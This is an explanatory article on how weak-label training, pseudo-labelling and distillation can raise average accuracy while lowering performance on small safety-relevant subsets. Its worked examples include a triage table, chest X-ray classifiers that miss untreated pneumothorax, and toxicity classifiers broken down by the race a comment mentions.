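# When average gains from weak labels hide losses on safety-relevant subsets

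## Weak labels, slices and averages that hide losses

In supervised learning, a program trains on many examples, each paired with the right answer, or label, and learns to match those answers. Accurate labels are expensive because they usually take an expert's time, so developers often train on cheaper ones from an older model, a keyword rule or a person working fast. A capable model trained this way often becomes more accurate than the source of its labels. Researchers usually show this by comparing average scores over a whole test set. But the average can rise while the model gets worse on one kind of input, sometimes one where mistakes do harm.

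Suppose a doctor's surgery wants software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The receptionist skims 20,000 old messages and marks each one. These marks are weak labels, meaning training labels from an imperfect source. A doctor then reads a few hundred of the same messages in full, checks the records and marks them again. The doctor's marks are trusted labels, accurate enough to treat as the truth when scoring a model. The receptionist is the teacher, or weak supervisor, and the language model that learns from the receptionist's marks is the student. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) uses the same arrangement, with a small set of trusted labels to correct the training on many labels of doubtful origin.

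The student can beat the receptionist because some of the receptionist's mistakes are random. A slip at the end of a long day can affect any message, so it leaves no pattern to learn. Systematic mistakes do follow a pattern, as when an annotator consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on certain demographic groups (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) warns that a student may learn these mistakes too if they are easy to learn. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) objects that much of the literature treats label noise as purely random when error often has structure.

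The usual measure of how far a student gets past its teacher also comes from Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones. It needs three scores, all against trusted labels: the teacher's, the student's, and that of a copy of the student trained on trusted labels instead of weak ones. The third score is the ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then:

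PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 1 means the student does as well with weak labels as it would have with trusted ones, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than its teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), which writes the same ratio in terms of error instead of accuracy, notes that it usually lies between 0 and 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher.

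Researchers now optimize for PGR as well as measure it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods; the agents reached 0.97. In work of this kind, any change that raises PGR on the test set as a whole counts as progress.

### How the average rises while a slice falls

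A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for subsets that are especially important to an application, and gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night. PGR on one slice uses the same formula, with all three accuracies measured on that slice alone.

If every input belongs to exactly one slice, average accuracy is a sum over the slices:

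average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

Here p is a slice's share of all inputs and a is the accuracy on that slice. The change in average accuracy is the sum of the changes on each slice, weighted by p, so a slice with 5% of the inputs changes the average by one twentieth of its own gain or loss.

Suppose that 5% of the surgery's messages describe a dangerous symptom in calm words, and the other 95% are ordinary. With made-up accuracies, the result might look like this:

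| Messages | Share | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 70% | 84% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Dangerous symptom, calm words | 5% | 70% | 50% | 90% | −1.00 |
| All | 100% | 70% | 82.3% | 90% | 0.62 |

The student's average is 0.95 × 84 + 0.05 × 50, or 82.3%. That is 12.3 points above the receptionist out of a possible 20, so the PGR is about 0.62, a good result by the standards of the field. But on the calmly worded emergencies, the student scores 20 points below the receptionist. Its PGR there is (50 − 70) / (90 − 70), or −1, which means it is as far below the receptionist as the ceiling is above.

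The receptionist labels most calmly worded messages "routine", but correctly labels a few as something else. Training that keeps the student from copying the receptionist's mistakes can also keep it from learning these exceptions, if the student does not distinguish them from the many ordinary messages that sound similar.

The average is a very weak check on such losses. If the student got every calmly worded emergency wrong, its average would still be 79.8% and its PGR 0.49. In general, if accuracy falls by ℓ points on a slice with share p and rises by g points on everything else, the average still rises as long as pℓ < (1 − p)g. With a 20-point loss on the slice and a 14-point gain elsewhere, the average would rise until the slice made up about 41% of all messages.

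Overall PGR behaves the same way because it is an average of the slice PGRs, each weighted by the slice's share times the gap between teacher and ceiling on that slice. In the example, this gap is 20 points on both slices, so the weights are the shares, and the unrounded overall PGR is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.615.

Chen and colleagues report a small example of this pattern on artificial data. A straight line separated more than 95% of their points correctly, but two small slices along the line followed a different rule. An ordinary neural network scored 96.56 overall on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A baseline that used data programming, a method for combining noisy labelling rules, scored slightly higher at 96.88. But the baseline did worse on both slices, scoring 44.12 against the ordinary network's 52.94 on one and 43.75 against 68.75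 on the other. The scores on the second slice are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very few test points, so the size of these drops deserves little weight.

PGR is generally unreliable on small slices. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested models on 500 mathematics problems, so each answer was worth 0.2 points of accuracy. The teacher scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, so one answer moved PGR by only about 0.02, and a rerun on 5,000 problems gave similar results. On a slice of 25 problems with the same gap, each answer would be worth 4 points, and two answers would move PGR from 0 to nearly 1. If the teacher and ceiling score the same on a slice, PGR is undefined. In these cases, the plain accuracies and the number of test inputs are a better guide.

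### Underperforming slices and degraded slices

Low accuracy on a slice does not show that training lowered it. A slice is underperforming if a model does worse on it than it does on average, and degraded if the trained student does worse on it than a named comparison model. The calmly worded emergencies are both. If the receptionist had scored only 40% on them, the slice would still be underperforming, because the student's 50% is far below its average, but it would not be degraded relative to the teacher.

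Much of the evidence that people cite for hidden failures shows that a model does worse on some subgroups than on others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automated search for patient subgroups in the results of a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier caught, ranged from 0.10 in one subgroup to 0.98 in another. A sensitivity of 0.10 is alarming, but the study compares each subgroup with the remaining patients under the same model, so it doesn't show whether another model, or an earlier version of this one, did better on the same people.

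Comparing models can reveal losses that an average hides. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for subsets of text on which one language model does worse than another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open language models across six updates, which were ordinary releases rather than experiments with weak labels. Average accuracy rose every time, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but the new versions failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. The paper calls these failures negative flips. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, depending on the update, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

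The change in accuracy on a slice is the share of its inputs that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong (negative flips). A slice degrades only when negative flips outnumber changes from wrong to right, so a few negative flips don't necessarily degrade it.

How the slice is chosen also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted test questions by which models had answered them correctly. On questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on trusted labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels scored 42.2%. The teacher's score on those questions is 100% by selection, so almost any student would look degraded there. A fair test needs a slice defined by a property of the inputs, such as calm wording, rather than by which questions the teacher got right.

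Any claim of degradation also depends on the comparison model, and there are three candidates:

- The teacher. A loss here means that the source of the labels would have done better on the slice than the model it trained.
- The student before training. A loss here means that training on weak labels damaged something the model could already do.
- The student trained on trusted labels. A loss here is the price of using weak labels instead of good ones.

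The same paper reports all of these in one experiment, averaged over 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models. The student started at 75.1%, and its teacher scored 79.2%. The student reached 82.5% after training on the teacher's labels, and 86.3% when trained on trusted labels instead. Training on the teacher's labels therefore put the student 3.3 points above its teacher and 7.4 above its starting score, but 3.8 below its score with trusted labels. PGR computed from these averages is about 0.46.

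Comparing the trained student with its teacher and with the student before training can give opposite results on the same slice. Suppose the teacher scores 40%, the student scores 65% before training and 50% after it, and the ceiling is 90%. The slice-level PGR is 0.2, a modest gain, although training lowered the student's score by 15 points. PGR doesn't include the student's score before training, so a table of slice-level PGRs would not show this loss. Studies differ in which comparison they make, and a finding against one comparison model does not carry over to the others.

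A developer with enough trusted labels to train the ceiling model would have little reason to use weak ones. Developers usually have only a handful of trusted labels, so *Discrepancies are Virtue* also compares the student with a strong model trained only on those few. It divides that model's error by the student's, counting only the error above the achievable minimum in both cases. A ratio below 1 means the developer would have done better to leave the weak labels out.

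### What makes a slice safety-relevant

A slice is safety-relevant because errors on it can cause serious harm, regardless of how often such inputs occur. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, however severe the harm.

At the surgery, the receptionist gets 300 of 1,000 messages wrong, and 15 of those are calmly worded emergencies. The student gets 177 wrong, including 25 of these emergencies. Using the student therefore removes 133 ordinary errors but adds 10 missed emergencies. If a missed emergency does more than about 13 times the harm of an ordinary error, the student does more harm overall, despite its better average. That threshold seems easy to exceed, since most ordinary errors here would mean an unnecessary phone call or a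 reply that comes a day late.

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, turns this kind of judgement into a score for testing self-driving cars. The weight of a driving condition is the product of four factors: how severe a missed hazard would be, how plausible the condition is on the road, how hard the hazard is to detect, and how likely good average results are to create too much trust. Frequency still counts, as it should when the testing budget is limited, but it does not determine the weight by itself. In a trial with 1,000 street images, night scenes had a weight of 0.19 and motion blur 0.05, although blur affected 10% of the images and only 0.2% were night scenes. Those two night images were far too few to measure performance at night.

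Slices where errors do serious harm are often small. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) cites the rough medical rule that serious disease is rarer than mild disease. It uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where such subsets go unrecognised within a single diagnostic label.

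The shares are even smaller in chat systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained signs of possible psychosis or mania. If a model went from handling every message in the first group well to handling every one badly, its average accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, less than the noise in most evaluations. OpenAI therefore also runs separate tests on difficult conversations of these kinds, in addition to measuring ordinary traffic. Even in these tests, the trusted labels are not fully reliable, since the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

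## Chest X-ray classifiers trained on labels mined from reports

Radiologists write reports on the X-rays they examine, so hospital archives already pair each image with an expert's description. Software can extract training labels from these descriptions at little cost. Chest X-ray classifiers trained on such labels soon matched radiologists on average, but one of them became the best-known example of a good average hiding dangerous errors on a subset of cases.

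### How software produced the labels

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built the database described in *ChestX-ray8* from the hospital archive of the US National Institutes of Health. It covered eight diseases. They later extended it to 14, and the larger version, ChestX-ray14, holds 112,120 frontal images from 30,805 patients.

They first ran two programs on the findings and conclusions in each report. DNorm uses machine learning to match disease mentions to a standard medical vocabulary, and MetaMap looks phrases up in a medical thesaurus. They merged the results to miss as few mentions as possible, then applied handwritten rules to discard any disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. The rules use the grammar of the sentence. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", they apply "clear of" to all three diseases, whereas a simple pattern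 search might register only the first as absent.

Two people annotated 900 reports by hand to check the labels. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped in the chest, 94.3% of the software's labels matched theirs, and the software found 98.8% of the cases they had marked. But the annotators worked from the reports, so these figures don't show whether the disease was visible in the image.

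In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked labels against 50 images from each class, accepting any label that the image could plausibly support. Only 70% of the labels for an enlarged heart were accepted, although Wang and colleagues had measured 100% against written reports. The lowest figure was 14%, for emphysema, a lung disease. Most of those images showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, and the software had not separated the two meanings of the word. A single radiologist's judgement can also be wrong, especially on images with reduced detail and no patient history.

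### Comparisons with radiologists

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer neural network on these labels to detect pneumonia. Four Stanford radiologists independently labelled 420 test images. With no agreed correct labels, the team scored each radiologist against the other three and the network, and the network against all four radiologists. The network's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.435, and the radiologists' average was 0.387.

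Oakden-Rayner cites an F1 of 0.288 for the original text-mined labels, measured against the Stanford team's annotations. If that figure refers to the same pneumonia test, the network seems to have matched the radiologists' readings much better than the labels it was trained on did.

The Stanford group followed this with a stricter test in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). They trained a new system, CheXNeXt, to detect all 14 findings, took the majority vote of three chest specialists as the trusted label, and compared the system with nine other radiologists. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one finding and worse on three,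 with no significant difference on the other 10. On pneumothorax, it scored 0.944 and the radiologists scored 0.940.

Emphysema shows how much the test labels matter. CheXNet had an AUC of 0.937 on emphysema when scored against text-mined labels, while CheXNeXt had 0.704 when scored against the specialists' labels. The networks and test images also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Still, a network that has learned to find air under the skin will score well on a test set that also labels this as emphysema. During CheXNeXt's training, a first group of networks relabelled the training images to repair the labels. But this step could only add diseases to an image, so it left the wrong emphysema labels in place.

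### Looking for subclasses by labelling them first

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to look for hidden subclasses in four datasets. In one, schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses that might matter and labels the test images with them, so that the model can be scored on each subclass. The method takes a lot of expert time and misses any subclass the expert doesn't think of. The list can also go out of date when a new treatment changes how patients look on an X-ray.

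The researchers first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five known subclasses. They trained a ResNeXt-29 network on the broad classes alone. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 points below accuracy on the class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass names within each class, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance cannot explain most of the difference.

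They then deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the mountain photographs in the training data. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the broad class fell only from 87% to 82%. Removing three quarters of the mountain photographs cut accuracy on mountains to 71%, again with only a five-point fall in the broad class. Accuracy on dolphins fell 14 points when the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs, but only five when they mislabeled a quarter.

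Oakden-Rayner labelled the subclasses in the medical datasets. Both models were DenseNets, the same type of network as CheXNet. An earlier project had trained one to find hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The team trained the other on 13,942 cases from MURA, a Stanford collection of X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. Radiologists had marked each MURA case as normal or abnormal during their routine work.

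The table gives the sensitivity for each subclass. The hip figures use the model's usual threshold, while the MURA figures use one at which the model wrongly flags half of the normal cases. Subclasses can overlap because some describe where a hip fracture is and others describe how it looks.

| Task | Subclass | Share of positive cases | Sensitivity | Difference from all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
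| Hip fracture | All | 100% | 98.1% | |
| | Subcapital | 26% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| | Cervical | 13% | 91.1% | −7.0 |
| | Pertrochanteric | 50% | 99.7% | +1.6 |
| | Subtrochanteric | 5% | 95.7% | −2.4 |
| | Subtle | 6% | 90.0% | −8.1 |
| | Mildly displaced | 29% | 98.3% | +0.2 |
| | Moderately displaced | 30% | 100% | +1.9 |
| | Severely displaced | 36% | 99.6% | +1.5 |
| | Comminuted (in several pieces) | 26% | 100% | +1.9 |
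| MURA, abnormal | All | 100% | 93% | |
| | Metal hardware | 11% | 100% | +7 |
| | Fracture | 30% | 89% | −4 |
| | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 80% | −13 |

Among the hip fractures, the model's sensitivity was significantly lower only for the subtle and cervical ones. At 90% sensitivity, it missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures.

The gap in MURA is larger, with an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware had the higher AUC even though it was the rarest of the three subclasses. Worn joints are often hard to see on an X-ray, unlike metal. Their training labels were also much worse, because the radiologists had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. The Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner that many radiologists took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. This gap probably does little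 harm, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

### Patients with and without a chest drain

The pneumothorax result came from error auditing, in which an expert looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work than labelling every possible subclass, and it can reveal groups that nobody thought to list. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, and can easily miss a rare group even if the model fails on nearly all of it.

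Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network that John Zech had trained to reproduce CheXNet. The network's AUC for pneumothorax on the ChestX-ray14 test set was 0.87, close to CheXNet's. Oakden-Rayner noticed that an unusual number of the cases it missed were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. Oakden-Rayner then marked whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

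The network's AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in patients without one. At a threshold where it falsely flagged half of the patients without pneumothorax, it missed 1% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

An alert from the software is of little use for a patient with a drain, who has already been diagnosed and is being treated. A second reading would help most with patients who have no drain, because they may have a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed, which can be fatal. Radiologists often miss small untreated cases because they are subtle. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflects patients whose doctors already knew about the problem.

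The published figures are not quite consistent. If each comparison used the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two slice AUCs, weighted by each slice's share of the pneumothorax cases. If 80% of those cases had drains, the overall AUC would be about 0.91. The published 0.87 implies a share nearer 60%. The untreated slice may therefore be larger than the paper suggests, but this doesn't change the AUC on either slice.

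A later, more comprehensively trained network did not have the same weakness. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested it on subgroups of pneumothorax patients. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and its performance in every subgroup was statistically no worse than on the whole test set. The researchers treated a difference of more than 0.05 in AUC as clinically significant.

### Wrong labels, coarse labels and a shortcut

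These cases have different causes and need different remedies. The emphysema labels were wrong, and so were many of the "normal" labels on worn joints. Better labels for the same classes would fix both problems.

The pneumothorax label was also too coarse. It is correct for patients with a drain, who have a pneumothorax in the clinical sense, but it puts treated and untreated patients in one class. Even perfect labels would not show that a model does worse on untreated patients. The hip fracture labels had the same limitation, although that dataset was high quality.

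A classifier can use the drain as a shortcut because the drain predicts the label in the training data, even though it does not determine whether the patient has the disease (a spurious correlation). Oakden-Rayner found that many patients with drains no longer had a visibly collapsed lung, so the tube was the main thing a network could learn from. Rajpurkar and colleagues published a heat map of the image regions that most influenced CheXNeXt's decision on one pneumothorax patient. The diagnosis was correct, but the map centred on the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung.

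However, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not measure the effect of the shortcut alone. Oakden-Rayner judged that only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on images without drains were correct, and the test set appears to use the same text-mined labels. If 40% of the supposed untreated cases have no pneumothorax, a good classifier should give them low scores, but the test counts those scores as mistakes. Suppose that the classifier can't tell these cases from other patients without the disease, so that its AUC on them is 0.5. Then its AUC on the real untreated cases, x, follows from:

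0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

This gives x = 0.95, about the same as the score for patients with drains. The assumption is extreme, because images with wrong labels probably look more like pneumothorax than the average image does. The 60% is also very rough, because it comes from a sample of 50 images, and if 80% of those had drains, only about ten did not. But wrong test labels could account for much of the gap.

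A more direct test would use patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. A network that relies on the drain should produce false positives for them. The database includes such patients. Wang and colleagues printed a sample report that describes a chest tube still in place and no pneumothorax.

Whatever its cause, the chest-drain result is a gap between treated and untreated patients within one model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not compare the network's performance on the untreated patients with that of its teacher, or with its own before training. The slice is underperforming, but the study doesn't show that it is degraded. A comparison with the teacher would be awkward anyway, because the teacher was software that worked from a radiologist's report, while the network had only the image. The experiment with wrong labels on mountains is closer to a test of degradation, because it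 compares a network trained on those labels with one trained on correct labels. But accuracy on the broad class fell there too, so it isn't an example of a rising average that hides a loss.

### Searching for groups by algorithm

The third method, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to search for subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group test images by their internal representation in each network just before its final output. In the pneumothorax class, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. A person looking through the two clusters would probably notice the difference.

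The method failed on MURA. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to reveal the problem. Clustering can only separate groups that the network already represents differently. The method also needs labels to calculate the error rates, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Later tools develop the same basic approach, including Domino and the GEORGE method from *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020).

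Recent work focuses on cases where metadata (recorded facts about a patient or an image) are missing or incomplete. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* extends the same group's 2025 study using Domino. It sorted chest X-rays into 15 clusters and compared these with groups based on metadata such as age and sex. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters and from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups based on metadata.

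Some of that difference arises because the researchers used the classifier's own predictions to help form the groups. In one group, the classifier predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, so it identified 98% of the true cases but correctly ruled out the condition in only 2% of the other patients. Any group made up mostly of positive predictions will show this pattern, whatever the patients have in common. AUC depends less on how many positive predictions a group contains, and by that measure only this group differed significantly from the rest.

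The study also could not explain why two groups of patients with similar recorded attributes, including tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The smaller group's sensitivity had a margin of error of 18 points either way, so the true difference could be much smaller.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered images by how much of each consists of fine detail and how much of broad light and dark areas, without using metadata or features from the classifier. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, in some cases nearly twice as much. These clusters could reveal problems with a scanner or image processing, but a doctor can't use them to identify which patients are at risk.

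### CAPRA

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method meant to keep the groups understandable when almost all metadata are missing. It needs a large training set with diagnoses but no metadata, and a small separate set with both. The developers choose properties that might matter, such as age, sex, camera or image quality. A separate model estimates each property from the image, and CAPRA uses the small set to correct how confident those estimates are.

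CAPRA then gives each property a weight based on two numbers. One, u, is how reliably the model can estimate the property. The other, Δ, is how much the diagnostic model's performance differs between groups defined by that property:

weight of property k = uₖΔₖ / (u₁Δ₁ + u₂Δ₂ + …)

A property therefore has a high weight only if the model can estimate it well and it is related to the errors. Developers can use the results to audit the diagnostic model, train it further with extra weight on images from groups where it does badly, or pass the groups to another training method.

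Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five existing training methods and tested each on chest X-rays and photographs of retinas and skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the known group where a model is least accurate, rose in 14 of the 15 tests. Balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, rose in 11. In the best retinal result, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.9% to 79.0% and balanced accuracy from 84.6% to 86.0%.

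The results on chest X-rays were weaker. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, did better alone than any combination that included CAPRA, and was the best method overall. Adding CAPRA to it lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. CAPRA's groups matched the direction of the X-ray beam in 70.5% of cases, slightly less than the 72.2% for groups based on the images alone. On retinal photographs, where the main source of error was the patient's age, the figures were 83.3% for CAPRA's groups and 37.6% for the image-only groups.

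The method did carry over to a new type of camera. Li and colleagues trained it on one set of retinal photographs and tested it on another taken with a handheld camera. The full version had a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, against 66.8% for a version without the final weighting, though the margins of error overlap.

CAPRA can only examine properties that someone has chosen in advance. For the chest X-rays, these were sex, age, the view and the direction of the beam. They did not include chest drains, so an audit using them could still have missed the untreated pneumothorax patients. CAPRA also relies on the diagnosis labels to measure errors, and the chest X-ray labels in this test came from software that processed radiology reports. If those labels are wrong more often in one group, the model will appear to fail there even when it is right.

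## Semi-supervised classifiers that help the easy classes most

Separate software produced the labels used to train the chest X-ray networks, but a model can also produce its own training labels. In semi-supervised learning, a developer has trusted labels for a few examples and none for the rest. With pseudo-labelling, the developer trains a model on the labelled examples, uses it to label the others, and then retrains it on both sets, often keeping only the predicted labels with high confidence. The model's early mistakes therefore become training labels.

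Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied which groups gain from this. They tested three methods:

- MixMatch makes several altered copies of each unlabelled image, averages the model's predictions on them and sharpens the average into a more confident label.
- UDA trains the model to make the same prediction for an altered example as for the original.
- MixText works on text and alters examples inside the network.

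UDA doesn't produce explicit labels, but it uses the prediction on one copy of an example as the label for the other, so Zhu and colleagues could analyse such methods together as training on noisy labels. They used photographs from CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, questions from Yahoo! Answers, news items from AG News, and online comments from Jigsaw Toxicity.

### The benefit ratio

For each group, Zhu and colleagues compared three models: a baseline trained only on the few trusted labels, the semi-supervised model, and an ideal model trained with trusted labels for all the data. The benefit ratio is:

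benefit ratio = (semi-supervised − baseline) / (ideal − baseline)

This ratio is PGR for a single group, with the baseline replacing the teacher. The baseline is what the developer would have had without unlabelled data, so a negative ratio means the group would have done better if the developer had ignored that data.

Classes with higher baseline accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios on CIFAR-10 and Yahoo! Answers, even though every class had the same number of examples. For some models with low baseline accuracy, the ratio was close to zero. On CIFAR-100, where the models learned only the broad classes, some subclasses had negative ratios.

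Their best-known example comes from MixMatch on CIFAR-10. With 25 labels per class, accuracy on automobiles started high and rose further, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. Accuracy on dogs fell in a second run with 185 labels, but that run had 25 labels for each of the first five classes and 12 for each of the others. Automobiles were in the first group and dogs, the harder class, were in the second, so dogs also had about half as many labels. With 150 labels, again split unevenly, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA.

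### When wrong pseudo-labels outweigh the extra data

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on a group's error rate after semi-supervised training. It holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ η + s + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

- η is the share of wrong labels in the combined training set. It equals the baseline's error rate times the share of the data that had no trusted label. This is the main source of differences between groups.
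- s measures how undecided the pseudo-labels are between classes. It is negligible if the method turns each prediction into one firm label.
- The last term is the error that comes from having only N examples. It assumes that they are independent, and poor alterations of the data make the effective number smaller.

The baseline has no pseudo-labels, so η drops out of its bound, but it has only the group's N_L trusted examples to learn from. If s is the same for both models, the semi-supervised bound is worse when:

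η > √(2 ln(4/δ) / N_L) − √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

The left side is the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, and the right side is the value of the extra data. For a class with 25 trusted labels among 4,500 images and δ = 0.05, the right side is about 0.55, so the class loses if more than 55% of its labels are wrong. With 250 trusted labels, the limit falls to about 14% because the extra data add less, but the baseline should also make fewer mistakes with that many labels.

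These figures are only a rough guide, because the condition compares two upper bounds and the real errors may be well below both. The analysis also assumes a single round of pseudo-labelling, while MixMatch and UDA update their predictions throughout training and can correct some early mistakes. A student that copied its pseudo-labels exactly would score the same as the baseline, so to do worse it has to extend the mistakes to examples the baseline got right, for instance by learning from mislabelled dogs that other dogs are cats.

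### Toxic comments about different groups

The Jigsaw results include both gains and losses. The task is to classify comments as toxic or not, and Zhu and colleagues grouped the comments by toxicity and by the race they mention. The table gives benefit ratios in percent. The first three runs used 400 trusted labels and the last used 800.

| Comments | Number in original data | Unbalanced | Labelled data balanced | All data balanced | All balanced, 800 labels |
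|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 466 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, Black | 1,673 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, Latin | 282 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, white | 3,254 | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 633 | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Non-toxic, Black | 1,879 | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | 511 | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
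| Non-toxic, white | 2,652 | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |

In the unbalanced run, the average ratio was 12.5%, but three of the eight groups lost accuracy. Rarity doesn't explain the result, because the largest group was one of those three and the smallest had one of the biggest gains.

For comments about Black, Latin and white people, the unbalanced run helped on either the toxic or the harmless ones and hurt on the other kind. This would happen if training made the model more or less likely to call comments about that group toxic. For example, if the model flagged more comments about Black people, it would catch more of the toxic ones but also wrongly flag more of the harmless ones. Part of the apparent loss of skill would then be a shift in the threshold, which a developer could correct.

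Balancing the labelled data left two negative ratios, and balancing the unlabelled data as well left one. Balancing the unlabelled data isn't practical, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires labels for that data. Doubling the trusted labels to 800 removed the last negative ratio. But the balanced test set had only about 142 comments per group, so a change of one or two points in accuracy is two or three comments, and the smaller ratios may be noise.

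### Group losses in knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation also trains a student on a teacher's outputs, but the student is usually trained on the true labels too, and the teacher is often the larger model. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the classes, which reflect how similar the classes are according to the teacher. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared distilled students with copies trained on the true labels alone. For the image results below, the teachers and students were the same size.

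| Data | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change on the worst or selected groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | +0.4 | Worst ten classes: −2.6 |
| UCI Adult (predicting income) | +3.1 | Asian men: −5.9; Black women: −2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | Worst class: +3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | Worst class: +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with some classes made rare | +1.9 | Worst class: +4.4 |

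ImageNet and UCI Adult are direct examples of a rising average that hides losses. The ImageNet result holds even if the two models have different worst ten classes. Under ordinary training, the distilled student's worst ten classes scored at least as high on average as the ordinary model's own worst ten, so they must have lost at least 2.6 points on average.

The other three rows show that such losses can be avoided, even for rare classes. Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to classes where the teacher is confidently wrong, since the student picks up these mistakes and can make them worse. Their method, AdaAlpha, gives the teacher less weight on classes where it does badly and no weight where it is wrong on average. On a version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, ordinary distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.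 AdaAlpha raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the worst ten classes to 4.2%.

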